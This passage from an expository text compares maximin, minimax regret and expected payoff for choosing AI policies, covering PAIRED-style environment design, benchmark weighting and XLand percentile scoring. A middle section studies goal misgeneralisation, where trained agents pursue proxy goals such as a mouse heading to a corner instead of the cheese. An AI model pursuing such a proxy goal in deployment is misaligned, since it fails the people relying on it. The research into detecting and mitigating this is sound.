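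Lim and Park propose choosing the worst case after the data arrive. The official could keep only the scenarios inside a conventional confidence region and minimise her largest regret over those. In the trial, the new treatment is better throughout any such region, so she would adopt it. To compare whole rules in advance, she needs a distribution over possible data but not over scenarios. That distribution does not affect her choice after a particular result, because she chooses the best action for each result separately.

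She loses the guarantee that, judged before the data arrive, no other rule has a smaller maximum regret. Opocher stresses that this guarantee applies to the method's average performance over possible samples, not to the particular recommendation it produces. A regulator who must publish a rule and apply it to hundreds of drugs has good reason to want this guarantee, much more than someone who makes a single decision after seeing the data.

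### Caution and the list of scenarios

Neither rule depends on how likely the worst case is. If the Cautious policy scored 3.1 on everything, maximin would still rank it above the Generalist, even though it would score 3.9 points lower on routine requests, 2.9 lower on unusual ones and only 0.1 higher on hostile ones. Minimax regret avoids this mistake, but its choice can also depend on a scenario that almost never occurs. Opocher notes that the distributions behind worst-case guarantees are often degenerate and implausible, which economists regard as a weakness of the approach.

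Puppe and Schlag show that Milnor's axioms do not always require such caution. Suppose a firm's profits in a recession are always lower than its profits in a boom. Maximin then ranks the firm's plans by their recession profits alone. But ranking them by their boom profits alone satisfies the same axioms, because the symmetry axiom applies only to scenarios that share possible payoffs. The original table has nearly this structure, with payoffs from 0 to 4 on hostile requests and 4 or more on all others. If no other payoffs were possible, the axioms would also allow a developer to ignore hostile requests. If a policy like the Guard could score 10 on hostile requests, the ranges would overlap and only maximin would satisfy the axioms.

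The choice also depends heavily on which scenarios are listed. If the developer leaves out hostile requests, the maximin choice changes from the Cautious policy to the Generalist, and the minimax regret choice changes from the Generalist to a tie between the Specialist and the Compromise. A single new scenario can determine the choice, but repeating a scenario has no effect, so a security specialist cannot change the result under either rule by listing the same attack six times, as he could with equal weights.

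With the customers whose old software accepts only the Laggard's files, the Laggard scores 10 and every other policy scores 0. Including these customers gives the Laggard the highest minimum payoff, 3, and the smallest maximum regret, 4, so both rules choose it even if there is only one such customer. If the Laggard scored just 0.01 with them, minimax regret would choose the Generalist again, because no policy's regret with these customers could exceed 0.01. Maximin would still choose the Laggard, the only policy that never scores zero.

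## What happens when agents are trained by each criterion

A developer can also apply these criteria before she has finished policies to compare. In reinforcement learning, an agent practises in simulated scenarios, and the choice of scenarios affects which policy it learns. In 2020, Dennis and colleagues matched three ways of choosing scenarios with three of the rules that Milnor studied.

| Training method | Practice scenarios | Criterion |
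|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Drawn uniformly at random | Expected payoff with equal weights |
| Payoff-minimising adversary | Those where the current policy scores lowest | Maximin |
| PAIRED | Those where its estimated regret is highest | Minimax regret |

The adversary in the second row is a separate program that learns to build scenarios. If training had to produce one of the five policies in the payoff table, exact versions of the first and third methods would produce the Generalist, and an exact version of the second would produce the Cautious policy.

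Dennis and colleagues also prove that almost any ranking of policies amounts to maximising an expected payoff if the distribution of scenarios can differ from policy to policy. The ranking mainly has to respect total domination, a relation so strict that no pair of policies in the table satisfies it. This allows strange rankings. For example, an evaluator could rank the Laggard above the Generalist by scoring the Laggard on routine requests, where it gets 6, and the Generalist on hostile ones, where it gets 3. The complete class theorem is much more restrictive because it uses the same prior for every policy.

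### PAIRED's three learners

An adversary that minimises payoffs in a maze can wall off the goal. Every policy then scores zero, and the agent learns nothing about the mazes it could solve. An adversary that maximises regret has no reason to do this, because regret is zero when no policy can reach the goal. But calculating regret requires the best achievable payoff, which is usually unknown for a maze that the adversary has just built.

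PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) uses a second agent to estimate regret. An adversary builds mazes, and both the protagonist, which is the agent the developer wants to train, and a second agent called the antagonist attempt them. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best payoff over several attempts minus the protagonist's average payoff. The adversary learns to make this difference large by building mazes that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist can't.

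Among such mazes, the adversary does best with the easy ones, because the agents get more reward for reaching the goal quickly. With a limit of 250 steps, reaching it in 25 steps gives a reward of 0.91, and reaching it in 200 steps gives only 0.28. If the protagonist fails in both mazes, regret is higher in the one solved in 25 steps. As the protagonist learns to solve the easy mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones.

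Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist follows a minimax-regret policy if the three learners reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist cannot gain by changing their behaviour together. An equilibrium in which no learner can gain alone is not enough. For example, the adversary might build only impossible mazes while neither agent ever moves. Neither agent can gain by moving, and the adversary cannot gain by building a solvable maze because the antagonist would not solve it. This is an equilibrium, although the protagonist has learned nothing. Without the condition on joint changes, the proof guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every maze, which is true here because both score zero.

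### When minimax regret guarantees success

The main argument of Dennis and colleagues for minimax regret concerns tasks where success and failure clearly differ. Suppose every success pays between $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$, every failure pays between $F_{\min}$ and $F_{\max}$, and the gap $S_{\min}-F_{\max}$ is wider than either range. Suppose also that some policy succeeds in every scenario where success is possible. Then any policy that minimises the largest regret also succeeds in all those scenarios.

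A policy that succeeds wherever possible can fall short of the best payoff only by the difference between two successes or two failures, so its regret is always smaller than the gap. A policy that fails in a solvable scenario has a regret at least as large as the gap, so it cannot have the smallest maximum regret.

Maximin gives no such guarantee. If one policy scores 0 in both of two scenarios and another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second, maximin selects the first policy, which gives up 100 points in the first scenario to avoid losing 1 in the second.

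Expected payoff can also select a policy that fails in one scenario. Suppose a safe policy scores 75 in each of five scenarios. Five risky policies each score 0 in a different scenario and 100 in the other four. The risky policies' expected payoffs average 80 under any prior, so at least one of them has a higher expected payoff than the safe policy. Minimax regret selects the safe policy because its largest regret is 25, while each risky policy has a regret of 100 in the scenario where it scores 0.

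This example is less favourable to minimax regret if the developer may mix policies. An even mixture of the risky policies has a payoff of 80 in every scenario, so it dominates the safe policy, and its largest regret is only 20. Minimax regret therefore selects the mixture, although it fails in a fifth of its runs. The guarantee holds only when a policy's payoff in each scenario is a definite success or failure, not an average of both.

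The assistant's payoff table doesn't meet the conditions either. Its scores range from 0 to 10 with no gap wider than 2.5, so they don't divide clearly into successes and failures.

### Results in mazes and on a simulated robot

Dennis and colleagues trained agents in small grid mazes where an agent sees only nearby squares. They then tested the agents, without further training, in human-designed mazes. The table shows the share of successful trials in the two hardest of these.

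| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---:|---:|
| Domain randomisation | 0% | 0% |
| Payoff-minimising adversary | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

Randomly placed blocks rarely form long corridors, so an agent can earn a high average payoff under domain randomisation without learning to follow them. The PAIRED agents trained on more mazes with long corridors because the adversary had learned to build them. Agents trained with domain randomisation also did well in simpler test mazes.

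The figures come from ten trials for each of five training runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Even the PAIRED agents failed most of the time. The researchers also chose each method's settings using a separate set of test mazes that included another labyrinth. The results therefore show that regret-based training helped with this kind of maze, but are weaker evidence about tasks the researchers had not considered.

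In a second experiment, Dennis and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot against an adversary that could push its joints, gradually raising the adversary's strength over 300 rounds. At full strength, the payoff-minimising adversary made the task impossible, and the robot's payoff stayed at zero for the rest of training. PAIRED kept the task solvable without a limit on the adversary, and its robots performed better when mass and friction changed.

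### Learning the wrong goal

The agents in the maze experiments failed because they couldn't find the goal. A capable agent may also fail by pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner. The mistake becomes obvious only when the cheese is somewhere else.

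Going to the corner is a proxy goal, meaning it usually leads to the same behaviour as the true goal. In an ordinary scenario, such as a maze with its cheese in the corner, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. Most other mazes are telling scenarios, in which some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best payoff on the true goal.

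Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and telling scenarios make up a share $\alpha$ of training. A policy that always pursues the proxy goal loses nothing in ordinary scenarios and at most 1 in telling ones, so its average payoff is within $\alpha$ of the best. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it may stop at any policy whose average payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training may therefore stop at a policy that pursues the proxy goal. When telling scenarios make up a share $\beta$ of deployment, this policy can fall short of the best average payoff by more than $\beta C$.

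For example, let $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ both be 0.01, $\beta$ be 0.9 and $C$ be 0.8. The policy's average in training is within 0.01 of the best, but its average in deployment is more than 0.72 below the best. The theorem shows only that this can happen. A particular learning algorithm may happen to produce a policy that pursues the true goal.

For minimax regret, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the opposite. If a policy's largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible, its average payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the best under any deployment distribution over the listed scenarios. In their main theorems, a policy can see which scenario it is in, so some policy does the best thing in each and has no regret anywhere. The smallest possible largest regret is therefore zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every scenario,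 so for every deployment distribution $q$

$$\sum_s q(s)\,r(\pi,s)\le\varepsilon.$$

Conversely, only policies whose largest regret is at most $\varepsilon$ have this guarantee under every deployment distribution, because a deployment could consist entirely of the policy's worst scenario. If the adversary can only find scenarios that come within $\delta$ of the largest regret, the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+\delta$.

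### What the theorems compare

When an assistant can tell which scenario it is in, the criteria need not conflict. An assistant that recognised every type of request and used the best policy for each would score 10, 6 and 4, and so dominate all five policies in the table. It would also have the highest expected payoff under every prior, the highest minimum payoff and no regret. A developer who could optimise exactly would find it by maximising expected payoff under any prior that gives every scenario a positive weight.

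The difference between the two theorems therefore comes from imperfect optimisation. A policy whose average payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the best can have a regret of up to $\varepsilon/p$ in a scenario with probability $p$. If $\varepsilon$ and $p$ are both 0.01, the regret can be as high as 1, the whole range of payoffs. If a policy's largest regret is at most $\varepsilon$, its payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in every scenario, however rare.

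A maximum regret of 0.01 is a much more demanding target than an average regret of 0.01. The theorems don't show that training can reach both with the same effort, so experiments have to show whether minimax regret is useful in practice.

They also assume that the adversary can produce telling scenarios and that the payoffs in those scenarios reward the true goal. The developer need not recognise the proxy goal or know in advance which scenarios are telling. The assumption about payoffs may be hard to satisfy for an assistant, since a rating system that works well on ordinary requests can be wrong about unusual ones. Training on the highest regret would then teach the assistant to follow the rating system's mistakes.

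### Three small worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory with a simulated mouse in three types of maze.

| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Telling mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese away from the corner |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 10 keys and 3 chests, not 3 keys and 10 chests |

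In the third environment, the mouse uses up one key on each chest. Collecting every key is nearly always sensible when keys are scarce, but it wastes time when there are more keys than chests.

The share of telling mazes in training ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and the trained mice were tested on mazes from the telling generator. Domain randomisation drew practice mazes directly from the training mix. The first regret-based method, robust prioritised level replay, drew mazes from the same mix but trained the mouse only on a stored collection of those with the highest estimated regret. The second, ACCEL, also made random changes to stored mazes and kept the new versions if their estimated regret was high. In the main experiments, these changes could produce many variants of a telling maze but could not turn an ordinary maze into a telling one.

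Mice trained with domain randomisation learned the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests unless at least about 10 per cent of the training mazes were telling. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. Mice trained on too few telling mazes learned to navigate but pursued the proxy goal. They did well in ordinary mazes, but in telling mazes they went to the corner, went to the dish or collected too many keys.

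The regret-based methods usually worked with a smaller share. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them worked when 1 per cent of the mazes were telling, and some worked with fewer. They did so by training agents on telling mazes much more often than those mazes appeared in the training mix. ACCEL with exact regret calculations performed well in all three worlds at every positive share tested, including 1 in 100,000.

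The thresholds depend on details of each world. In Cheese on a Dish, for example, the mouse's input repeated the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the researchers included each position once, even domain randomisation worked fairly well with few telling mazes. They cite an earlier experiment by Lauro Langosco and others, in a different game, where making 2 per cent of the levels telling prevented the problem.

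Regret-based training also took about twice as long in two of the worlds, because it involved evaluating mazes as well as training on them. To check whether more practice would close the gap, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended domain randomisation in Cheese on a Dish from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. The longer training solved the problem when 1 in 1,000 mazes was telling, but with fewer telling mazes it still did worse than most regret-based methods had done after 200 million steps. So extra computing time doesn't fully explain the advantage of regret-based training in this world.

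None of the methods could find telling mazes that they couldn't generate. When the training mix contained none, ACCEL succeeded only after the researchers allowed it to move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. A developer can therefore use these methods without knowing how often each kind of maze will occur, but she still has to know what might vary. Even with telling mazes in training, some mice failed when the cheese was in particular positions, so the methods did not always reach a minimax-regret policy.

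Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained mice against a payoff-minimising adversary in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests. These mice did badly even in ordinary mazes. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese was unreachable in about 80 per cent of the adversary's stored mazes for most training mixes, compared with about 18 per cent of randomly generated ordinary mazes. If the list of mazes includes an impossible one, every policy's lowest payoff is zero, so maximin permits all policies, including one that never moves.

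### Estimating regret

Regret-based training did not always help. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it had to estimate regret from the mouse's attempts. It estimated regret as the best payoff achieved so far in a maze minus the current policy's average payoff there. ACCEL did well when it used the exact best possible payoff instead.

The error occurs because chests are scarce in the telling mazes, so the mouse seldom gets a high payoff there by luck. Suppose the mouse could open three chests but has never opened more than one, and its current policy also opens one. Ignoring the small bonus for speed, the true regret is 2 but the estimated regret is 0. ACCEL then discards the maze and stores more copies of mazes with higher estimates. Copying mazes helped ACCEL in the other worlds but probably made this error worse.

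Researchers can calculate exact regret only when they have another way to solve each scenario. These experiments used a program that finds shortest paths, which had to compare 21,600 possible collection orders in each Keys and Chests maze. Exact regret can't be calculated for unusual requests, because nobody has a comparable program that finds the best possible answer to them.

*TRACED* (2025) describes two common substitutes. Maximum Monte Carlo uses the highest payoff observed so far, much like the estimate that failed in Keys and Chests. Positive value loss compares the agent's prediction of its future payoff with what happens during an attempt, then averages the amounts by which the agent did better than predicted, counting all other cases as zero. If an agent always fails in some scenario and correctly predicts that it will, this estimate is zero, even if a better policy would easily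 succeed.

Estimating regret weakens the theoretical guarantees. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) repeats the result that, under certain conditions on the rewards, a policy at equilibrium solves every solvable scenario. That result assumes the adversary maximises true regret. If it maximises an estimate instead, the game changes, and the mouse may have the wrong goal at equilibrium.

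PAIRED has the same weakness when its antagonist learns too little, because mazes that neither agent can solve have zero estimated regret. Dennis and colleagues tried using the best agent from a population as the antagonist, and tried letting two agents swap roles. Both versions did worse than the original, perhaps because the adversary could no longer coordinate with a fixed antagonist.

### When the policy cannot see the scenario

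A real assistant can't always tell a hostile request from a routine one, so it may be unable to give the best response to both. Some regret is then unavoidable, and the guarantee of Abdel Sadek and colleagues becomes weaker. Instead of staying within $\varepsilon$ of the best available average, a policy that nearly minimises the largest regret stays within $\varepsilon+g(q)$, where

$$g(q)=\min_\pi\max_s r(\pi,s)-\min_\pi\sum_s q(s)\,r(\pi,s).$$

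The first term is the lowest worst-case regret that any available policy can achieve, and the second is the lowest average regret under the deployment distribution.

Of the five policies in the table, the Generalist has the lowest maximum regret, 3. Under the 80/15/5 mix, the Specialist has the lowest average regret, 0.5. The difference between these two regrets is 2.5, so the theorem guarantees only that the Generalist's average payoff is within 2.5 points of the best. The Generalist's average payoff is 1.95 points below the best.

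Expected payoff and minimax regret conflict again whenever no single policy is best everywhere. A developer who is fairly sure of the 80/15/5 mix would lose almost 2 points per request by training for minimax regret. The theorem still limits her loss if the mix turns out to be different, but that is no reason to ignore what she knows about the mix.

### When unavoidable regret stops learning

Unavoidable regret can also stop an agent from learning things it could do well. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, so the agent can do no better than guess. It gets 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one, so guessing gives it an average payoff of 0 and a regret of 1 in each maze.

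Suppose the adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where the reward is at most 0.9. The agent's regret in these can't exceed 0.9, even if it stands still. An adversary that maximises regret will therefore keep choosing the T-shaped mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and never give it practice in the others.

A policy that guesses in the T-shaped mazes and solves all the others dominates one that guesses in the T-shaped mazes and stands still in the others. But both have a largest regret of 1, so minimax regret doesn't distinguish between them. A developer choosing from a list of finished policies can break the tie by discarding the dominated one, but a training program has no such list, and which policy it finds may depend on chance.

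Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter criterion, applied in several rounds. The first round finds an ordinary minimax-regret policy and the scenarios that its adversary selects, then fixes the policy's behaviour after every history that could occur in those scenarios. The next round removes those scenarios and minimises the largest regret over the rest, changing only behaviour after other histories. This repeats until no scenarios are left.

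Later rounds provably never raise the largest regret, either overall or among the remaining scenarios. The result may still fall short of the best possible for the remaining scenarios, because some of them may share histories with earlier ones, where the agent must keep its earlier behaviour.

One test of ReMiDi, a training method based on this idea, used a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. In some scenarios, the agent can see which lever is correct and gets 1 for pulling it or −1 for pulling another. In others, it cannot see the answer and the payoffs are 10 and −10. When the agent has to guess, its average payoff is about −9.7 and its regret is about 19.7. When it can see the answer, its regret is at most 2, even if it always pulls a wrong lever.

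Standard regret-based training therefore concentrated on tasks where the answer was hidden. The agent guessed correctly on these about once in 64 attempts, the best possible rate, but it failed when it could see the answer. An agent trained with ReMiDi did equally well when the answer was hidden and was always correct when it was visible.

ReMiDi also helped in simulated robotics, where some scenarios required the robot to guess an arbitrary action and others required it to walk. On the walking task, a four-legged robot averaged −50 after standard regret-based training and 257 after ReMiDi. In another experiment, the adversary could blindfold an agent in a maze. Standard training then used blindfolded mazes almost exclusively, but the agent still learned to solve many normal ones.

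Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain a lot of unavoidable regret, and they acknowledge that such regret had not caused major problems in many earlier benchmarks. Inaccurate regret estimates may even have helped by keeping the adversary from concentrating on the scenarios with the highest true regret. ReMiDi also requires checking whether a given history could have occurred in an earlier scenario, which is easy in a lever game but much harder for conversations with an assistant.

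*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects practice scenarios by learnability instead of estimated regret. A scenario is learnable if the agent solves it sometimes but not reliably. A common measure of learnability is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. It is zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds, and highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time.

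Choosing mazes by their learnability score avoids wasting practice on impossible mazes and doesn't require knowing the best achievable payoff. But an agent that guesses in the T-shaped mazes succeeds half the time, so those mazes get the highest possible score even though the agent cannot improve there. Ordinary mazes that it solves half the time score equally high, so it may still learn from those. The score may work less well against goal misgeneralisation. If a mouse always goes to the corner, it never succeeds in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so those mazes get the lowest score even though the mouse's regret there is high.

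## Scoring AI systems across many tasks

Benchmarks usually summarise a system's results as an average over many test questions. This average is an expected payoff, and the composition of the test suite acts as its prior. If a suite has $n_k$ questions of type $k$ out of $n$ in all, and a system averages $u_k$ on that type, its overall average is

$$\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,u_k.$$

Each question type's weight in the overall score is its share of the questions, even if the designers didn't intend that share to predict real use. They may have included few hostile questions only because good ones are expensive to write.

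Suppose a suite has 800 routine, 150 unusual and 50 hostile questions, and the five policies get the payoffs in the original table. The average over all 1,000 questions gives the same ranking as the 80/15/5 mix, with the Specialist first. If the designers instead average within each type and then average the three results, the types have equal weight and the Generalist ranks first. The designers could report either number as the "average score".

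### How much the weights matter

*BenchScope* (2026) tests how changing the weights affects a ranking based on six language-model benchmarks. It draws 10,000 random sets of weights, using a parameter that controls how unequal the weights tend to be.

| Random weights | Trials in which the leading model changed |
|---|---:|
| Very unequal | 63% |
| All weightings equally likely | 38% |
| Moderately close to equal | 19% |
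| Close to equal | 12% |

When all weightings were equally likely, 23 different models took first place at least once. The percentages depend on how the random weights vary, so 38 per cent is not the chance that a given leaderboard has the wrong leader. A change of leader also matters little if the top models are almost tied.

The ranking as a whole was more stable. Two of the benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BBH, give nearly the same information: their scores have a correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro reversed the order of only about 3 per cent of pairs of models, and nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten, but 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. Keeping only the four least representative of the six benchmarks reversed about 12 per cent of pairs. *BenchScope* concludes that the choice of benchmarks matters more than their weights, although leaving out a benchmark is the same as giving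 it a weight of zero.

Under equal weights, a group of related benchmarks gains influence as it grows, just as repeated scenarios do. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, keep all the benchmarks but give less weight to those whose descriptions resemble many others. These weights can mislead when different models have reported scores on different benchmarks. If five related benchmarks each carry a fifth of their group's weight, and a model has a reported score on only one of them, the group counts for much less than intended. Lin and Lin therefore recalculate the weights for each model, using only the benchmarks on which it has reported scores.

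Correcting for similar tests keeps the overall score from depending on how many of them people have published, but it doesn't show what users will ask. If most users want help with code, a suite with many similar coding benchmarks may be closer to the mix of tasks in deployment before the correction than after it.

A benchmark can also let its users choose the weights. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes a benchmark with a "weight family", the set of all weightings that users may request when they compare models. An evaluator could treat this family as a set of priors and apply the unanimity rule. If the family contains only equal weights, the rule gives the usual leaderboard. If it contains all weightings, one model's weighted average is never below another's only if it does at least as well on every task.

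### Rankings that depend on other models

Scores on different measures may not share a scale, so some leaderboards average ranks instead. One common version is the mean win rate, the average share of rivals that a model beats. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examines such rules on HELM MMLU, which records the accuracy and efficiency of 23 older language models in 57 subjects.

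Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models in high-school world history by their average rank on accuracy, response time and answer length. Claude-3-Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models but faster than Claude-3-Opus. GPT-3.5 moved up to fourth and Claude-3-Opus fell to fifth, although neither model had changed. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. The Guard had a similar effect on minimax regret.

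Comparing two models by majority vote across the measures avoids this problem because it ignores all other models. The model that does better on more measures wins. But the votes can form a cycle, and the researchers found measures that produced cycles in 51 subjects. In formal logic, for instance, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. The researchers searched for these cases, so the counts show that cycles and reversals are easy to produce, but not how often they affect published rankings.

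Majority votes cannot cycle if the measures are "single-peaked". This means that one can line up the models so that, on each measure, models rank lower the further they are on either side of the top-ranked one. Of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures tested, 1,426 met this condition in all 57 subjects. An evaluator can check whether it holds before relying on majority votes.

### Percentiles in XLand

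In 2021, DeepMind tried to score agents across a huge range of tasks without reducing the results to a single average. Its XLand environment is a simulated 3D world where each task combines a landscape, a game and the other players. An agent earns reward while its goal is satisfied, for example while it holds a purple sphere.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) criticizes two usual criteria, the average score and the worst score across tasks. A plain average gives too much influence to tasks with high attainable scores and can hide complete failure on a small group of tasks. The worst score does not show progress if even one task is impossible.

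They therefore compared agents in three steps:

1. Calculate an agent's average score in each game across different worlds, against the least favourable of the available co-players, and divide it by the best score that any mixture of known agents achieves on the same measure. The result lies between 0 and 1.
2. Sort the agent's normalised scores and record every whole percentile from 0, its worst game, to 50, its median.
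3. Rank one agent above another if it is at least as high at all 51 percentiles and higher at one or more.

Stooke and colleagues call this Pareto dominance, but it differs from scenario-by-scenario dominance because sorting the scores discards which task each one came from.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 6 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 |

A scores 6 on the first task and 1 on the second, while B scores 0 and 5. With equal weights, A is ahead at every percentile because its lower score beats B's lower score (1 to 0) and its higher score beats B's higher score (6 to 5). But if the second task makes up 90 per cent of real use, A averages 1.5 and B averages 4.5.

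If all percentiles count, A's advantage is what statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance. Under a mix $p$, policy $\pi$ stochastically dominates $\pi'$ if

$$\Pr_{s\sim p}\bigl(u(\pi,s)\ge t\bigr)\ \ge\ \Pr_{s\sim p}\bigl(u(\pi',s)\ge t\bigr)\quad\text{for every score }t,$$

with strict inequality for at least one $t$. In other words, whatever score one chooses, $\pi$ reaches it at least as often. A policy that is at least as good in every scenario meets the inequality under every mix. The converse also holds, because some mixes put all their weight on a single scenario.

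Changing the mix of requests can reverse which policy stochastically dominates the other. The Specialist scores 10, 4 and 0 on routine, unusual and hostile requests, and the Guard scores 0, 0 and 10. With equal weights, their sorted scores are 0, 4, 10 and 0, 0, 10, so the Specialist dominates. When the mix is 20% routine, 30% unusual and 50% hostile, each policy scores 0 half the time. The Guard scores 10 the rest of the time, while the Specialist scores 4 on 30% of requests and 10 on 20%, so the Guard dominates.

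In XLand, the evaluators' choice of test tasks served as their prior. They combined 1,678 pairs of worlds and games with seven co-players to make 11,746 tasks. They included equal numbers of games at different levels of competitiveness and balance, removed trivial games, and added worlds with features that their generator rarely produced. This gave broad coverage of XLand, which has no real users whose tasks the mix could match. A developer who used the method for an assistant would need a different justification for her mix.

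Comparing scores only up to the median makes the ranking more favourable to broad competence. Suppose one agent scores 0.3 on every task, and another scores 0.2 on 60 per cent of tasks and 1 on the rest. The first agent ranks higher because it is ahead at every percentile up to 50, even though the second has a higher average score, 0.52. An evaluator who cares about total output on these tasks would choose the second.

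The ranking can also change when someone trains a better agent. If the best known score on each of the two tasks above is 10, A's normalised scores are 0.6 and 0.1 and B's are 0 and 0.5. If a new agent then scores 20 on the first task, A's normalised score there drops to 0.3. A's higher score is now below B's higher score of 0.5, so A no longer dominates. Stooke and colleagues accept moving standards because nobody knows the best possible score in advance.

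### A single percentile or pass mark

Percentile dominance leaves many agents unranked, but evaluators can rank them all by comparing their scores at a single percentile. The 20th-percentile score is the highest score that an agent reaches on at least 80 per cent of tasks. It reflects weaknesses that a median would miss, and it doesn't depend on a single impossible task. Evaluators still have to choose a mix of tasks, and they usually have to sample from it because there are too many tasks to test. DeepMind's later version of XLand, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), has more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks.

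A small change in the mix can change the 20th-percentile score a lot. Suppose every request earns exactly the payoff in its column. Under the 80/15/5 mix, the Specialist scores 10 and the Generalist scores 7. If routine requests fall to 79 per cent and unusual ones rise to 16, the scores become 4 and 6, although the Specialist's average barely changes, from 8.6 to 8.54. The score also doesn't measure how badly a system does on the worst fifth of tasks, which could include all hostile requests.

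An evaluator can instead set a pass mark and count how often a policy reaches it. In robust decision making, a planning method developed at RAND, analysts run policies through many scenarios and often count those in which each policy's payoff is acceptable. The table shows how many of the three scenarios each policy passes at different pass marks.

| Policy | Pass mark 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
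| Specialist | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Generalist | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cautious | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Compromise | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Laggard | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The Cautious policy wins with a pass mark of 4, and the Generalist and the Laggard tie with a mark of 5. The Laggard can tie despite being dominated because the count doesn't measure how far a policy exceeds the mark. This method works best when the pass mark has a meaning outside the test, such as the highest error rate a contract allows.

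Counting the scenarios a policy passes requires no explicit probabilities, but it gives every listed scenario equal weight, so splitting one scenario into several can change the result. At a pass mark of 5, the Generalist passes two scenarios and the Guard passes one, but listing hostile requests as six separate scenarios would raise the Guard's count to six. When analysts generate scenarios by varying a simulator's settings, the ranges they choose can change the result in the same way.

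When all scenarios are weighted equally, one policy stochastically dominates another if it passes at least as many scenarios at every pass mark and more at some mark. An evaluator who can't defend a single pass mark could therefore compare pass rates at all of them, but this would again leave some policies unranked.

### Several measures of quality

An assistant's answers can be accurate but unclear, so an evaluator may have several scores for each task. Suppose she measures accuracy as a percentage and grades clarity as poor, fair or good. She knows that a gain of 20 points in accuracy is larger than a gain of 10, but she can't say how many points of accuracy a step from fair to good is worth.

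Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, compare systems without settling that trade-off. They consider every utility function that respects what the evaluator does know. System $C$ dominates $C'$ if its expected utility is at least as high under all of them:

$$\sum_D p(D)\,u\bigl(\phi(C,D)\bigr)\ \ge\ \sum_D p(D)\,u\bigl(\phi(C',D)\bigr)\quad\text{for every permitted }u.$$

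Here $\phi(C,D)$ is the list of scores that system $C$ gets on data set $D$, and $p(D)$ is the weight of that data set. Linear programming finds the permitted utility function that is least favourable to $C$ relative to another system. If $C$ does at least as well as the other system under that function, $C$ dominates it. The evaluator keeps every system that no other system strictly dominates.

For example, suppose two systems always get the same grade for clarity. On one data set, system A has 90 per cent accuracy and B has 70. On another, A has 50 and B has 60. Under equal weights, A doesn't dominate B in the ordinary stochastic sense because A's lowest score is lower. A does dominate B under the generalised method, because its 20-point lead on the first data set outweighs B's 10-point lead on the second. If A's clarity were fair and B's were good, neither system would dominate, because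 the result would depend on how much clarity matters relative to accuracy.

The weights of the data sets still matter. With equal clarity, B dominates A once the second data set makes up more than two thirds of the mix. The method therefore uses one prior and many utility functions. Bewley's unanimity rule instead uses many priors with a single payoff scale. A developer who was unsure about both the future mix and the value of clarity would need many priors and many utility functions.

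Jansen and colleagues estimate the weights by treating the available data sets as equally weighted, independent draws from all relevant ones. They randomly reassign the two systems' results to test whether an observed advantage could be due to the choice of data sets. In simulations with seven artificial classifiers and between 7 and 18 data sets, this test recovered the true order at least as well as a cautious test based on average ranks. But a benchmark's designers seldom draw its data sets at random from future tasks, and the test cannot correct for a biased choice. A significant result also shows that two systems differ but does not strictly prove that one dominates.

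### Letting an adversary choose the weights

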